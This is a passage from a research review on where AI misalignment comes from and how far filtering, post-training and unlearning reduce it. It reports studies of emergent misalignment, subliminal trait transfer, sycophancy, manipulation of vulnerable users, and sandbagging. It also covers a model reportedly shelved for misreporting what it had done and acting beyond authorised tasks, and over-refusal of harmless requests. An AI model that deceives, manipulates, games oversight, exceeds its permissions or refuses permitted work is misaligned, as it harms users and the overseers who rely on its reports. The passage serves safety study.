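The effect is well established, but its size depends heavily on how it is measured. The 20% figure comes from eight questions chosen by the researchers. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that the rate was 6% on a set of 48 questions fixed in advance. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that such rates change substantially when the same answers are scored with a different judge or threshold, and that the rates do not separate misalignment from a general loss of ability.

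The control experiments are more informative than the rates. Betley, Tan and colleagues also trained models on secure code, on insecure code requested for a computer security lesson, and on data that taught them to accept harmful requests. None of these models showed the broad misalignment. The lesson code had the same flaws as the code that caused the misalignment, so a filter that checked only the code could not have distinguished the harmful training set from the harmless one.

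One explanation is that a model treats its training examples as evidence about the sort of character it should be. Suppose a model initially assigns a 1% probability to the author of a reply being malicious, and that a malicious author is 20 times as likely as an honest one to supply insecure code without a warning. One such example raises the probability to about 17%, and a second raises it to about 80%. If the user asked for flawed code to teach a class, an honest author would be just as likely to supply it, so the probability would stay at 1%. Training can have a similar effect even if the model never calculates this explicitly. A competing explanation is that the weight changes that help a model write insecure code also happen to affect its other behaviour.

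Several studies have found features inside language models that correspond to characters. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to separate the activity of GPT-4o's base model into features. The "toxic persona" feature, which steered the model towards misalignment most effectively, was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in the pretraining text.

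*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* goes further by blocking such features during training. Its researchers found a small set of directions in the activations of an open model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, before any harmful fine-tuning. They then removed the part of the activations that lay along those directions. For perpendicular directions vᵢ of length 1, this replaces the activations h with

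h′ = h − Σ (h · vᵢ) vᵢ

Doing this throughout the harmful fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding activity along the same directions made an untreated model misaligned in up to 45.4% of cases. The model therefore already had the harmful character, and fine-tuning on bad examples made the model use it. This is strong evidence for one model, though *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* describes the reason for the broad effect as contested.

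Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for text linked to the features that caused misalignment in four open models. They found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful power. A developer who filtered out all such writing to prevent misalignment would lose a good deal of fiction and history, and nobody has shown that the features would then disappear. The finding supports the view that the sources of a tendency are scattered through ordinary text.

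Emergent misalignment also makes the relearning test harder for tendencies than for knowledge. Training on insecure code can bring out hostility that is absent from the examples, but no amount of it would teach a model which mutations let a virus spread through the air.

### Traits carried by numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it generate sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers and asked it ordinary questions, such as what its favourite animal was. The student often acquired the teacher's preference, which the researchers call subliminal learning.

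The researchers filtered the data before training the student. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that a format check removed between 23% and 38% of the number sequences. When the teacher was a misaligned version of GPT-4.1, Cloud and colleagues also banned 34 numbers, because a number such as 666 might itself hint at misalignment. The student still became misaligned. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or reasoning instead of numbers.

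In these experiments, a trait passed from teacher to student only when both started from the same base model. A simplified version of the theoretical argument shows why that might matter. Suppose that the two models begin with identical weights and that fine-tuning then changes the teacher's weights by a small amount δ. On any input x, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about J(x)δ, where J(x) records how a small change in each weight affects each output. One small training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights by

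Δθ = η J(x)ᵀ J(x) δ

where η is a small positive constant. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is

δ · Δθ = η ‖J(x)δ‖² ≥ 0

The overlap is never negative, whatever the input. The student therefore tends to move towards the teacher's weights as it learns to imitate the teacher's numbers, and those weights also affect what it says about owls. If the student had started with different weights, the change δ would have a different effect in its network, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

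Later work suggests that a shared starting point makes the effect much stronger but is not necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, ran thousands of experiments with small open models. They counted the students that favoured the teacher's animal more strongly than every comparison student did. The comparison students were trained on numbers from a model without the preference. The last column gives the typical increase in the probability of naming that animal, among the counted students only.

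| Teacher and student (Pythia models unless stated) | Students above every comparison student (%) | Median increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of pretraining text | 47 | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order of text | 16 | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order of text | 19 | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14 | 2.5 |

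These increases leave out the less successful students, so they overstate the average effect. Most of the experiments also used models with only 160 million parameters. Even so, the comparison weakens the claim that developers can rule out the problem by using unrelated teachers and students.

It is still unclear what carries the trait. In the Pythia experiments, Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, and 40% to 92% of the effect remained. In the OLMo models only 5% to 36% remained, so the frequencies don't fully explain the effect. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, but Tang and colleagues also produced it by training all the weights.

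*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traced the trait to a single direction in the teacher's activations. When the researchers suppressed that direction while the teacher wrote its numbers, the student barely learned the trait. This suggests that tendencies pass through seemingly unrelated text because they require little information. Identifying one favourite among 1,000 animals takes only about ten bits (log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10), which thousands of number sequences can easily carry. A laboratory procedure contains far more detail, and the model cannot obtain it by strengthening something it already has.

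Subliminal learning matters when developers use one model to rewrite another's training data, or train a student to imitate a teacher after unlearning. It does not explain how models learn abuse from human writing, because people do not share weights with a language model. Besides checking the text for harmful content, developers would need to know which model wrote it and how that model behaves. The risk may be limited for simple, well-chosen teachers. According to Nature Asia's summary of the study, favourite animals and trees are simplistic traits, and researchers still need to find out how more complex ones might pass between models.

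### An experiment that could decide the matter

The best test of the conjecture would use the same filtering procedure, model size and relearning test for one piece of knowledge and one tendency. Researchers could train three models of the size O'Brien and colleagues used: one on unfiltered text, one on text without a small field of biology, and one on text without verbal abuse. The two filters should catch the same share of their targets. The researchers should replace discarded text so that all three models learn from the same amount, and then give them the same post-training.

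The researchers would next retrain the filtered models on equal amounts of the material that the filters had removed. They could measure recovery in the same way for both:

recovery = (score after retraining − score before) / (unfiltered model's score − score before)

The score for biology would be accuracy on questions about the field, and the score for abuse would be the share of provocative prompts that drew an abusive reply. Suppose filtering cut the rate of abuse from 40% to 10%, and 100 steps of retraining raised it to 34%. Retraining would have restored 24 of the 30 percentage points lost, or 80%. If biology accuracy had recovered only 5% of its loss after the same 100 steps, the conjecture would have passed a serious test.

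Relearning speed is an imperfect measure, though. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports a way to rewrite some of a model's weights that slows retraining without changing the model's outputs. Similarly, 2 × 3 and 200 × 0.03 are equal, but the same small change to the second factor affects one product much more than the other. After this treatment, the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model relearned more slowly than the strongly filtered one, even though it had been trained on all the biology text. The researchers would therefore need to try several ways of retraining each model, including some that undo such rewriting.

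A larger version of the experiment could also test the two parts of the conjecture separately. It would add a fact that appears on thousands of ordinary pages and a tendency that comes mainly from text on one subject, such as the misaligned choices that Tice and colleagues studied. If the common fact returned quickly and the added tendency did not, the spread of the source documents would matter more than whether the pattern was knowledge or a tendency. If both tendencies returned quickly and both facts slowly, O'Brien and colleagues would be right to distinguish between knowledge and tendencies.

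## Manipulation and deception

Manipulation is an especially poor target for data filtering. Filters can recognise text about AI by its subject and at least some abuse by its words, but manipulation has no distinctive subject or wording, because a swindler and a friend giving good advice can use the same sentences. This overlap also makes it hard to tell whether any other method has removed manipulation.

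### One sentence in two settings

Suppose Maya asks an assistant whether to put her savings into a new restaurant, and it replies, "I'd be careful about taking your sister's advice on this." If her sister owns the restaurant, this is honest advice about a conflict of interest that Maya can weigh for herself. But if her sister is an accountant who has warned her that the restaurant will probably fail, and the assistant's operator earns a commission when people invest, the assistant is using the same sentence to turn Maya against the person most likely to protect her, while hiding its reason.

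The difference is the assistant's purpose and what Maya knows. If the assistant disclosed the commission, she could discount its advice, and the sentence would be closer to an open sales pitch. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) identifies manipulation partly by this kind of concealment. It also considers whether the influence exploits a weakness and is tailored to the person.

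A filter for training text usually lacks the background that would show whether a sentence is honest or manipulative. If people use a sentence honestly nine times out of ten, deleting it everywhere removes nine honest passages for each manipulative one. A better classifier can't improve that ratio unless the surrounding text contains another clue. Keyword lists worked for biology papers and for writing about AI, but no list of words separates manipulation from advice.

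Manipulation can also build up over a conversation. The assistant might begin by sympathising with Maya's worries about money, then suggest that her sister has always been too cautious, and only later mention that other investors are about to commit. In *CogManip*'s four-turn conversations, evasive answers and agreement with the user's views were more common early on, invented facts and false authority were concentrated in the middle, and emotional pressure came mainly towards the end. A classifier that scores whole conversations is more likely to detect this sequence than one that scores single messages, but it still can't check what Maya's sister told her.

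### Skills that manipulation shares with tact

A manipulator needs to predict what someone else believes and how that person will react. So do a good teacher who holds back a complication until the pupil is ready for it, a negotiator who keeps her lowest price to herself, and a novelist who has to make a liar convincing.

Dönmez and Falenska (2025), in *I understand your perspective*, looked for these skills in arguments written by language models. They had three models reply to posts on social and political subjects from ChangeMyView, an online forum where people invite others to change their minds. They used classifiers to detect nine social signals in the replies, such as trust, support and similarity. Nearly all the models' replies expressed trust in the other person, often with an opening like "I understand your perspective". Trust was the second least common signal in the human replies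 that had changed someone's mind. When crowdworkers compared the two kinds of reply, they judged the model's more likely to persuade in 83% of cases.

The models were old (Llama 2, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5), and the crowdworkers were guessing what would persuade somebody else. But good mediators and counsellors use the same signals, so filtering out the writing that teaches these signals would make a model worse at mediation and counselling. Dönmez and Falenska say that training on human preferences tunes models to communicate this way, but their comparison can't confirm that because every model they considered had already been through post-training.

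### What training adds to human text

Human writing gives a base model many examples of flattery and deceit. Post-training then affects how often the model flatters or deceives, and can make it do so more often.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) gave early evidence of how this happens. The researchers analysed Anthropic's helpfulness data, which records which of two replies a person preferred. They described each pair of replies by 23 features and fitted a statistical model that predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model. Other things being equal, people preferred replies that matched the user's beliefs.

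Later work makes this look less like a simple taste for flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that preferred replies in three collections were only somewhat more validating on average, and that the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate, as it is when the user is right. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured how strongly preference data and the sample replies used in supervised fine-tuning each activated a direction inside the model associated with flattery. Both leaned towards flattery, but among the models tested, only OLMo 3 had preference data that leaned further than its sample replies.

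A small bias in the comparisons can still have a large effect. Suppose evaluators choose the more flattering of two replies 55% of the time. In the formula for the reward model, that corresponds to a difference in score of log(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.2. The ideal result of preference training multiplies the odds of the flattering reply by

exp(0.2/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty for leaving the starting model. If β is 0.1, the odds rise about 7.4-fold, and a model that flattered users 20% of the time before training would do so about 65% of the time afterwards. Real training stops short of this ideal, but the calculation explains how mildly biased data could produce a very flattering product.

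Companies can also train on feedback from users, such as clicks on a thumbs-up button. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) simulated this with reinforcement learning. The models reliably learned extreme forms of manipulation and deception. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while treating everyone else properly. At that rate, a tester who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. The study deliberately used feedback that a model could exploit, so it is better evidence that such training can teach manipulation than of how often it does so in products.

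OpenAI had a milder version of this problem in April 2025. It released an update to GPT-4o, then the model in ChatGPT, on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Willison, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, quotes the company's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The statement he was discussing, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, promised changes to training and system prompts to steer the model away from flattery. In the meantime, OpenAI restored an earlier version, which had presumably learned from much the same human writing. This suggests that the update's training made the difference.

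The most direct way to separate the two influences is to compare a base model with its post-trained version. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, did this in conversations between two language models. They measured how far the speaker moved the listener's beliefs from the truth:

misalignment = (1/n) (Σ |φᵢ − bᵢ after| − Σ |φᵢ − bᵢ before|)

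Here φᵢ is 1 if fact i is true and 0 if it is false, bᵢ is the probability the listener assigns to fact i being true, and n is the number of messages from the speaker. Suppose a house has no garage, and a buyer initially thinks there is a 50% chance of one. The seller remarks that parking is never a problem, and the buyer's estimate rises to 90%. This adds 0.4 to the total before the division by n, even if the remark is true and so would not add to a count of false statements. On 60 conversations, the new measure correlated at 0.79 with human ratings of deceptiveness, compared with 0.61 for the count of false statements.

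The table gives the scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, for two sizes of Llama 3.1 that were not instructed to deceive. Higher scores mean more deception.

| Speaker's task | 8B base | 8B post-trained | 70B base | 70B post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuade a buyer to view a house | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Persuade a patient to live healthily | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Persuade someone to give to charity | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
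| Bargain over a set of items | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

Post-training reduced deception in five of the eight comparisons but increased it on the house task for both model sizes. Abdulhai and colleagues say that post-trained models often became more deceptive in bargaining too, but these figures don't support that for Llama. The base models misled their listeners in every task, so they had already learned to deceive in pretraining, or at least to be careless enough with facts to have the same effect. The researchers suggest that the 70B base model did little harm as a seller because it could not fully carry out a selling strategy. If so, post-training made it more able to mislead people by making it better at selling.

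### Measuring manipulation in people

Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on people who believed their choices had real consequences. Participants rated their view of a public policy, an investment or a food supplement on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read cards that favoured one side. The rest talked with the model for at least five exchanges while it pursued a hidden goal of winning them over. In one version, the researchers instructed the model to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the other, they gave it the same goal but told it not to deceive or invent information. Participants then rated their view again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment.

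An automatic judge found manipulative cues in 30.3% of the model's replies about public policy when its instructions called for them, and in 8.8% when the instructions didn't. So telling the model not to deceive did not eliminate manipulation. On policy questions, the model changed people's beliefs more than the cards did under both sets of instructions, with no significant difference between the two sets. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, and disparaging other people was associated with more. These are correlations, and the researchers did not correct them for the number of tests they ran.

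The results also varied with the subject and the country. The model was most effective on investments and least effective on health, where the version without manipulative instructions was less likely than the cards to strengthen a belief. Participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. A developer that tested a model only on American voters would therefore learn little about its effect on Indian patients. The comparison with cards can't isolate the effect of manipulation, because a conversation may change someone's mind by answering their questions well.

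Shen and colleagues tested the connection between tactics and effects more directly. They had 1,035 people ask GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as on loneliness or investing, over five to ten exchanges. Some conversations had a hidden incentive, which was either beneficial or harmful (making the user dependent on the assistant, for example). Participants rated a related belief before and after the conversation, and their ratings moved up or down by an average of nearly 16 points out of 100.

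The researchers then ran detection prompts from four earlier projects on all the conversations. The rating of overall persuasiveness had a correlation of 0.137 with the size of the change. The other eight scores, which covered qualities such as truthfulness and the presence of manipulative tactics, had correlations between −0.05 and 0.04. Shen and colleagues stress that the detectors may still be good at detecting tactics, which is a different task from predicting their effects. But a developer who used them to filter training text would be selecting passages by scores that barely correlate with how much the passages change a reader's mind.

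Language models did better when Shen and colleagues asked them to predict each person's final rating. The changes they predicted had correlations of 0.38 to 0.46 with the real ones. But the best model's typical error was about 20 points, compared with about 22 for predicting the average change for everyone. Such predictions might help a company compare large groups of conversations, but they are far too inaccurate for judging a single one.

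### Measuring manipulation in simulations

Studies with people are slow and can't expose them to serious harm, so *CogManip* uses a language model as the user. The researchers wrote a few sample scenarios, had Gemini 3.1 Pro generate most of the rest, and kept 1,000 after screening them by hand. Each scenario gives the user a personality, a weakness and a dilemma. The study tested 13 models as the assistant, with GPT-4o as the user in every conversation. GPT-4o also rated each of 15 manipulation strategies from 0 to 10, using the assistant's replies and written reasoning.

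Four models had average totals above 30 out of a possible 150: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2. They were among the most capable models in the test, but GPT-5.4 was about as capable and scored significantly lower, so more capable models are not necessarily more manipulative.

Flattering feedback was among the most common strategies. Flat denial of facts and doubling down on a falsehood never appeared in 13,000 conversations. The researchers think post-training penalises these blunt tactics and leaves subtler ones, such as reframing the user's perspective. This is plausible, but the benchmark includes no base models, so it can't show whether the blunt tactics were present before post-training.

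The totals warrant some caution. They rose as the simulated users became less able to resist (manipulation and resistance had a correlation of −0.89), but the researchers calculated this from 65 averages, which hide most of the variation between conversations. Strategic sandbagging, in which the assistant feigns weakness, was one of the three most common strategies, yet users resisted more where it was more common. Either the strategy doesn't work or the judge was counting harmless modesty as manipulation.

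Instructions made a large difference to DeepSeek-V3.2. When the researchers told it to be objective and respect the user's autonomy, its scores for emotional blackmail and encouraging dependence fell by 1.03 and 1.41 points. When they told it to steer the user or prolong the conversation, both scores rose. GPT-5.4's effect on users hardly changed either way. The researchers recommend auditing system prompts, which seems sensible because a commission like the one in Maya's case might be stated there explicitly, even if nothing in the conversation reveals it.

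### Rewarding a seller for honesty

Abdulhai and colleagues also tried to remove deception by training on whole conversations. Llama 3.1 8B played the seller in the house task, and after each conversation, reinforcement learning rewarded it for succeeding at the task, for leaving the buyer with accurate beliefs, or for both. Scoring the whole conversation matters because a seller can mislead a buyer gradually without making any single remark that deserves a penalty.

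The best method reduced the deception score to 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the ordinary post-trained model, a fall of 77.6%. The task score fell by about a quarter, from 0.53 to 0.40, though Abdulhai and colleagues describe this as no significant sacrifice. Some of the loss may be a proper consequence of honesty, since a truthful seller will attract fewer buyers to an unsuitable house. Many developers might prefer supervised training on filtered conversations, which reduced deception to 0.25 and kept the task score at 0.52.

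The method needs a list of the true facts and an estimate of what the listener believes. A simulated house sale provides both, but there is no such list for advice about a career or a marriage. A model could also frighten someone into a decision while leaving them with entirely accurate beliefs. The reported results come from the same task the model practised, with simulated buyers, and include no relearning test.

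### Unlearning deception under pressure

Tang and Khanna studied a narrower kind of deception, in which a model gives a false answer to a question that it answers correctly in a neutral setting. Their improved method, PACT (pressure-aware counterfactual training), starts from paired contexts, as do the alternatives they compared. They asked the model the same question neutrally and under a system prompt that pressed it to agree or to misstate a fact, and kept the pair only if the answer changed from true to false.

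The pairs therefore record each model's own failures. QwQ-32B gave in to the user on 36.5% of 7,268 candidate questions in which the user was mistaken, and the DeepSeek model on 17.6%. Adding the misstated facts brought the totals to 2,760 pairs for QwQ and 1,359 for DeepSeek. Each model trained on up to 500 of its pairs.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO), which researchers also use to unlearn facts, makes false answers less likely without specifying what should replace them. Suppose a model under pressure gives a false answer 60% of the time, a vague and flattering one 30% of the time and an honest one 10% of the time. If training cuts the false answer to 6% and the others grow in proportion, the vague answer rises to about 70% and the honest one to about 24%. After NPO, the DeepSeek model still deceived users in 25.0% of cases. QwQ's rate fell to 2.5%, but 20 of the 25 answers that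 the researchers checked dropped the false claim and kept the flattery. One told the user that their intuition was "so close" to the truth. Another unlearning method, SSPU, made QwQ give in to pressure more often than before.

Copying the neutral answers works much better against deception. For a question x, it minimises

loss = −log p(neutral reasoning and answer | x, pressure)

A model that learned this perfectly would satisfy

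p(reply | x, pressure) = p₀(reply | x, neutral)

where p₀ is the original model. The right-hand side doesn't depend on the system prompt that applied the pressure, so the easiest way to satisfy the equation is to ignore that prompt. The models learned to do so well beyond the training questions, which is why they stopped keeping secrets and following harmless instructions. QwQ's reasoning under pressure mentioned the user 99.8% of the time before training and 34% afterwards. The damage had limits, since the models could still play roles, write fiction and argue an assigned side.

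PACT changes the reply that the model copies. Before the neutral reasoning, it inserts a short passage in which the model notes the pressure and decides to answer on the merits. It also mixes in harmless system prompts with the original model's own replies to them:

loss = −log p(acknowledgement, neutral reasoning and answer | x, pressure) − log p(original reply | harmless instructions)

Deception fell from 66.6% to 1.0% in QwQ and from 50.4% to 2.5% in the DeepSeek model. QwQ answered 73.1% of questions correctly under pressure, up from 4.9% and close to its 73.4% in the neutral setting. Both parts of the method were necessary. QwQ kept only 9 of 30 secrets without the harmless instructions. It kept 26 without the acknowledgement, but it mentioned the user in its reasoning only 40% of the time, which would make it harder for a developer reading that reasoning to notice pressure.

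PACT also made the models less likely to accept users' suggestions. On questions that QwQ could not answer alone, the rate at which it accepted a correct suggestion fell from 82% to 30%, and the rate for wrong suggestions fell from 58% to 4%. A model that can't tell correct suggestions from wrong ones has to reject some of both, but this will annoy users who know more than it does.

The treatment seems to carry over better to flattery than to other deception. Tang and Khanna tested models trained to copy the neutral answers without the acknowledgement. When a user pushed back over three turns, QwQ gave in 3.0% of the time, compared with 76.6% before treatment. Few of the training examples involved a role that gave the models a reason to lie about facts. On new questions of that kind, treatment only roughly halved the rate of lying, from 44% to 21% in QwQ and from 35% to 18% in the DeepSeek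 model.

PACT did no better than simple copying at making the change last. Ten further training steps on deceptive answers brought most of the deception back in QwQ. In the DeepSeek model, the same steps raised the share of answers that an automatic matcher flagged from 6.8% to 78.6%, which is higher than the untreated model's 63.1%.

Tang and Khanna delayed the return by simulating the attack during unlearning. When they added this defence to simple copying, ten steps brought QwQ back to only 4.0% and the DeepSeek model to 10.7%. But 25 examples or a higher learning rate defeated it in QwQ, whose reasoning then mentioned the user only 7% of the time. The researchers suggest combining the defence with PACT, which might preserve more of the model's attention to its instructions.

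Even a lasting version of PACT would cover only part of manipulation, because it needs a question with a true answer and a neutral setting in which the model gives that answer. The sentence about Maya's sister isn't true or false in the way that a claim about a factory's location is, and the model could also say it in the neutral setting.

### The GPT-6.1 Astra decision

Deception seems to remain a problem even for OpenAI, which has far more resources than these research teams. On 28 September 2026, the company said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests, sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done, and went beyond the tasks that users had authorised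 without checking with them.

This kind of deception resembles an employee's false progress report more than flattery, and human text may not be its main cause. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at finishing difficult tasks instead of stopping early. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that keeping an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles was difficult. If training rewards finished work, and graders can't always tell it from a convincing claim that the work is finished, a model may learn to make that claim. That would resemble what Williams and Carroll's models learned from user feedback. This explanation is only a guess, because OpenAI says it has yet to investigate the cause.

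The reports contain no rates or descriptions of individual tests, so nobody outside the company can judge how much worse the model was. But GPT-6 Astra had done very well on OpenAI's tests of restraint and its successor did worse, which shows that good conduct in one model does not guarantee it in the next. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI will keep the same base model for future versions of GPT-6 and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour. The company evidently expects to correct the problem in post-training, without filtering the training text and training a new base model.

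## How much usefulness is lost, and who loses it

Almost everyone who uses an assistant has a harmless purpose, so harmless users bear most of the loss when safety measures make it less useful. Critics argue that these measures often fail to stop the few people they are meant for. A determined attacker can reword a request or download an open-weight model, while a student who gets a refusal may give up. The loss also falls unevenly, on people whose work, language or identity resembles something a filter screens out or a model has learned to avoid. Standard benchmarks rarely reveal this, so a developer could truthfully report no loss of general ability even if the assistant had become much less useful to a small group of users.

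### Refusals of harmless requests

XSTest, released in 2023, made over-refusal easy to measure. Its 250 harmless prompts resemble harmful ones, often because a word has two meanings, as when a programmer asks how to kill a process. OR-Bench, released in 2024, has prompts in ten sensitive categories. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes the usual scoring method, in which a language model labels each reply as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal. Both kinds of refusal count toward the score.

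Indirect refusals matter because a reply can be long and polite but still useless. The human evaluators in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) counted a reply as a refusal if it seemed helpful but withheld the main thing the user had asked for. Searching for stock refusal phrases is simpler but will miss many of these replies.

Nguyen and colleagues used the simpler method on XSTest when they compared ways of training three base models to refuse. The table gives the percentage of harmless prompts each model refused.

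| Base model | Before training | Plain supervised training | Training with reasoning chains | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.0 | 59.6 | 42.8 | 34.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.4 | 36.0 | 0.8 | 31.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.2 | 62.4 | 24.0 | 32.0 |

Poor training can evidently make a model both less safe and more likely to refuse harmless prompts, so these results don't fit well with the view that over-refusal is a tradeoff for safety. Of the three methods, plain supervised training produced the most refusals of harmless prompts in all three models. It also left the most harmful replies on StrongREJECT, a set of direct and disguised harmful requests. On WildJailbreak, a larger set of adversarial prompts, it again left the most harmful replies in Llama and Gemma, while Qwen gave slightly more after training with reasoning chains. Reasoning chains made Gemma much safer on StrongREJECT and barely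 increased its over-refusal.

Commercial models now refuse harmless requests much less often. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested six production models in August 2026, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 5,914 harmless prompts, mostly from over-refusal tests. The models answered nearly everything in the older tests. This fits Anthropic's own report that Opus 5 refuses few harmless requests.

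This is real progress on the problem XSTest set out to measure. It is weaker evidence that over-refusal has gone away, because developers have known these prompts for years and can train on similar ones. The tests also leave out a whole class of refusals because, as *Blind Refusal* (2026) points out, they call a refusal false only when the request is plainly safe. They would not count it against a model if it refused to help someone get around an employer's unlawful ban on discussing pay, because that is a request for help breaking a rule, although most people would probably want the model to help.

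### The reasoning cost of safety training

Learning to refuse may also make a model worse at reasoning. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this on s1.1-32B, an open model that had learned to reason at length before answering. They trained all its weights on 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals, in five passes through the set. One version of the training data had a short, fixed piece of reasoning before each refusal, and the other had long chains of reasoning. The table gives accuracy on two mathematics tests and one science test, along with the share of 1,000 harmful prompts that drew a harmful reply.

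| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH500 (%) | GPQA (%) | Harmful replies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning to reason | 16.7 | 65.2 | 40.4 | 16.7 |
| After learning to reason | 40.0 | 91.6 | 58.6 | 60.4 |
| With short refusals added | 13.3 | 48.8 | 35.4 | 0.8 |
| With reasoned refusals added | 30.0 | 87.4 | 51.5 | 30.8 |

Training on short refusals made the model very safe but erased all its gains from learning to reason. Its average on the three tests fell from 63.4% to 32.5%, below the 40.8% it had scored before it learned to reason. Training on reasoned refusals lowered the average by only seven points, but almost a third of the model's replies were still harmful. Huang and colleagues conclude that this trade-off seems unavoidable when developers teach reasoning first and safety afterwards.

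The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. The safety examples contained no mathematics or science problems, and the short ones repeated the same brief reasoning a thousand times, so the model may simply have learned to reason less about everything.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, kept the short refusals and changed how much of the model could move. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix W and trains a small correction:

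W′ = W + (α/r) BA

B has r columns, A has r rows, and α is a constant that sets the size of the correction. With r = 1, training sets only 8,192 numbers to correct a matrix of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which holds about 16.8 million weights. Xue and Mirzasoleiman argued that refusing is a simple behaviour that needs few numbers, and that changing millions of weights to teach it disturbs the reasoning stored in them. Training with r = 1 made three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters about as safe as full training did, and their accuracy in mathematics, science and programming stayed close to the original. The 14-billion-parameter model lost a little on programming, and the smallest model improved.

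This is a strong reply to Huang and colleagues, since the refusals were the same kind. But while LoRA preserved reasoning, it did not work well for preserving the ability to follow instructions, which is most of what an ordinary assistant does. The researchers also measured only safety and reasoning, so the models may have refused many harmless requests. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found a less encouraging result for SafeLoRA, a related technique meant to keep a model safe while developers fine-tune it for something else. SafeLoRA made Llama models safer but consistently lowered their ability.

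Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, trained models on safety and reasoning together and tried to stop one from undoing the other. At each training step there is a direction s in which changing the weights would most improve safety, and a direction r that would most improve reasoning. If s · r is negative, the two conflict, and the method replaces s with

s′ = s − (s · r / ‖r‖²) r

Suppose the reasoning direction r is (1, 0) and the safety step s is (−3, 4). The safety step would move the model three units backwards on reasoning. The correction changes it to s′ = (0, 4), which keeps most of the safety gain. A very small step along s′ cannot harm the reasoning tasks in the training data. Real steps are larger, so the researchers can prove only that the remaining harm has a limit.

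In their model with 7 billion parameters, the average score on five tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge fell from 65.5% to 64.8%, and the paper describes the safety tax as effectively eliminated. The score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 39.8% to 33.7%, partly offset by small gains on other tests. Over-refusal changed much more, rising from an average of 4.7% to 47.7% of the prompts in three collections of harmless requests. When the researchers added harmless but alarming requests to the training, over-refusal fell to 22.3%, while the average safety score fell only from 99.0% to 96.1%.

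A developer who looked only at the reasoning scores would have missed the largest loss. Overall, the evidence suggests that crude training causes severe damage to reasoning and that careful training avoids most of it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a slight loss usually remains. However, all of these experiments used open models that outsiders had retrained. Companies can mix safety and reasoning examples throughout post-training, so their results may differ.

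### Knowledge that a model keeps but withholds

A model may still contain the answer to a question it refuses. In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) tested for this by giving 26 models 864 questions about social attitudes in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa. The questions came from two large opinion surveys, with 1.53 million human responses. Twenty-nine of them concerned subjects that safety training often targets, such as homosexuality, domestic violence and religious tolerance.

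They scored each answer by its distance from the national average:

accuracy = 1 − |model's answer − survey average| / (top of scale − bottom of scale)

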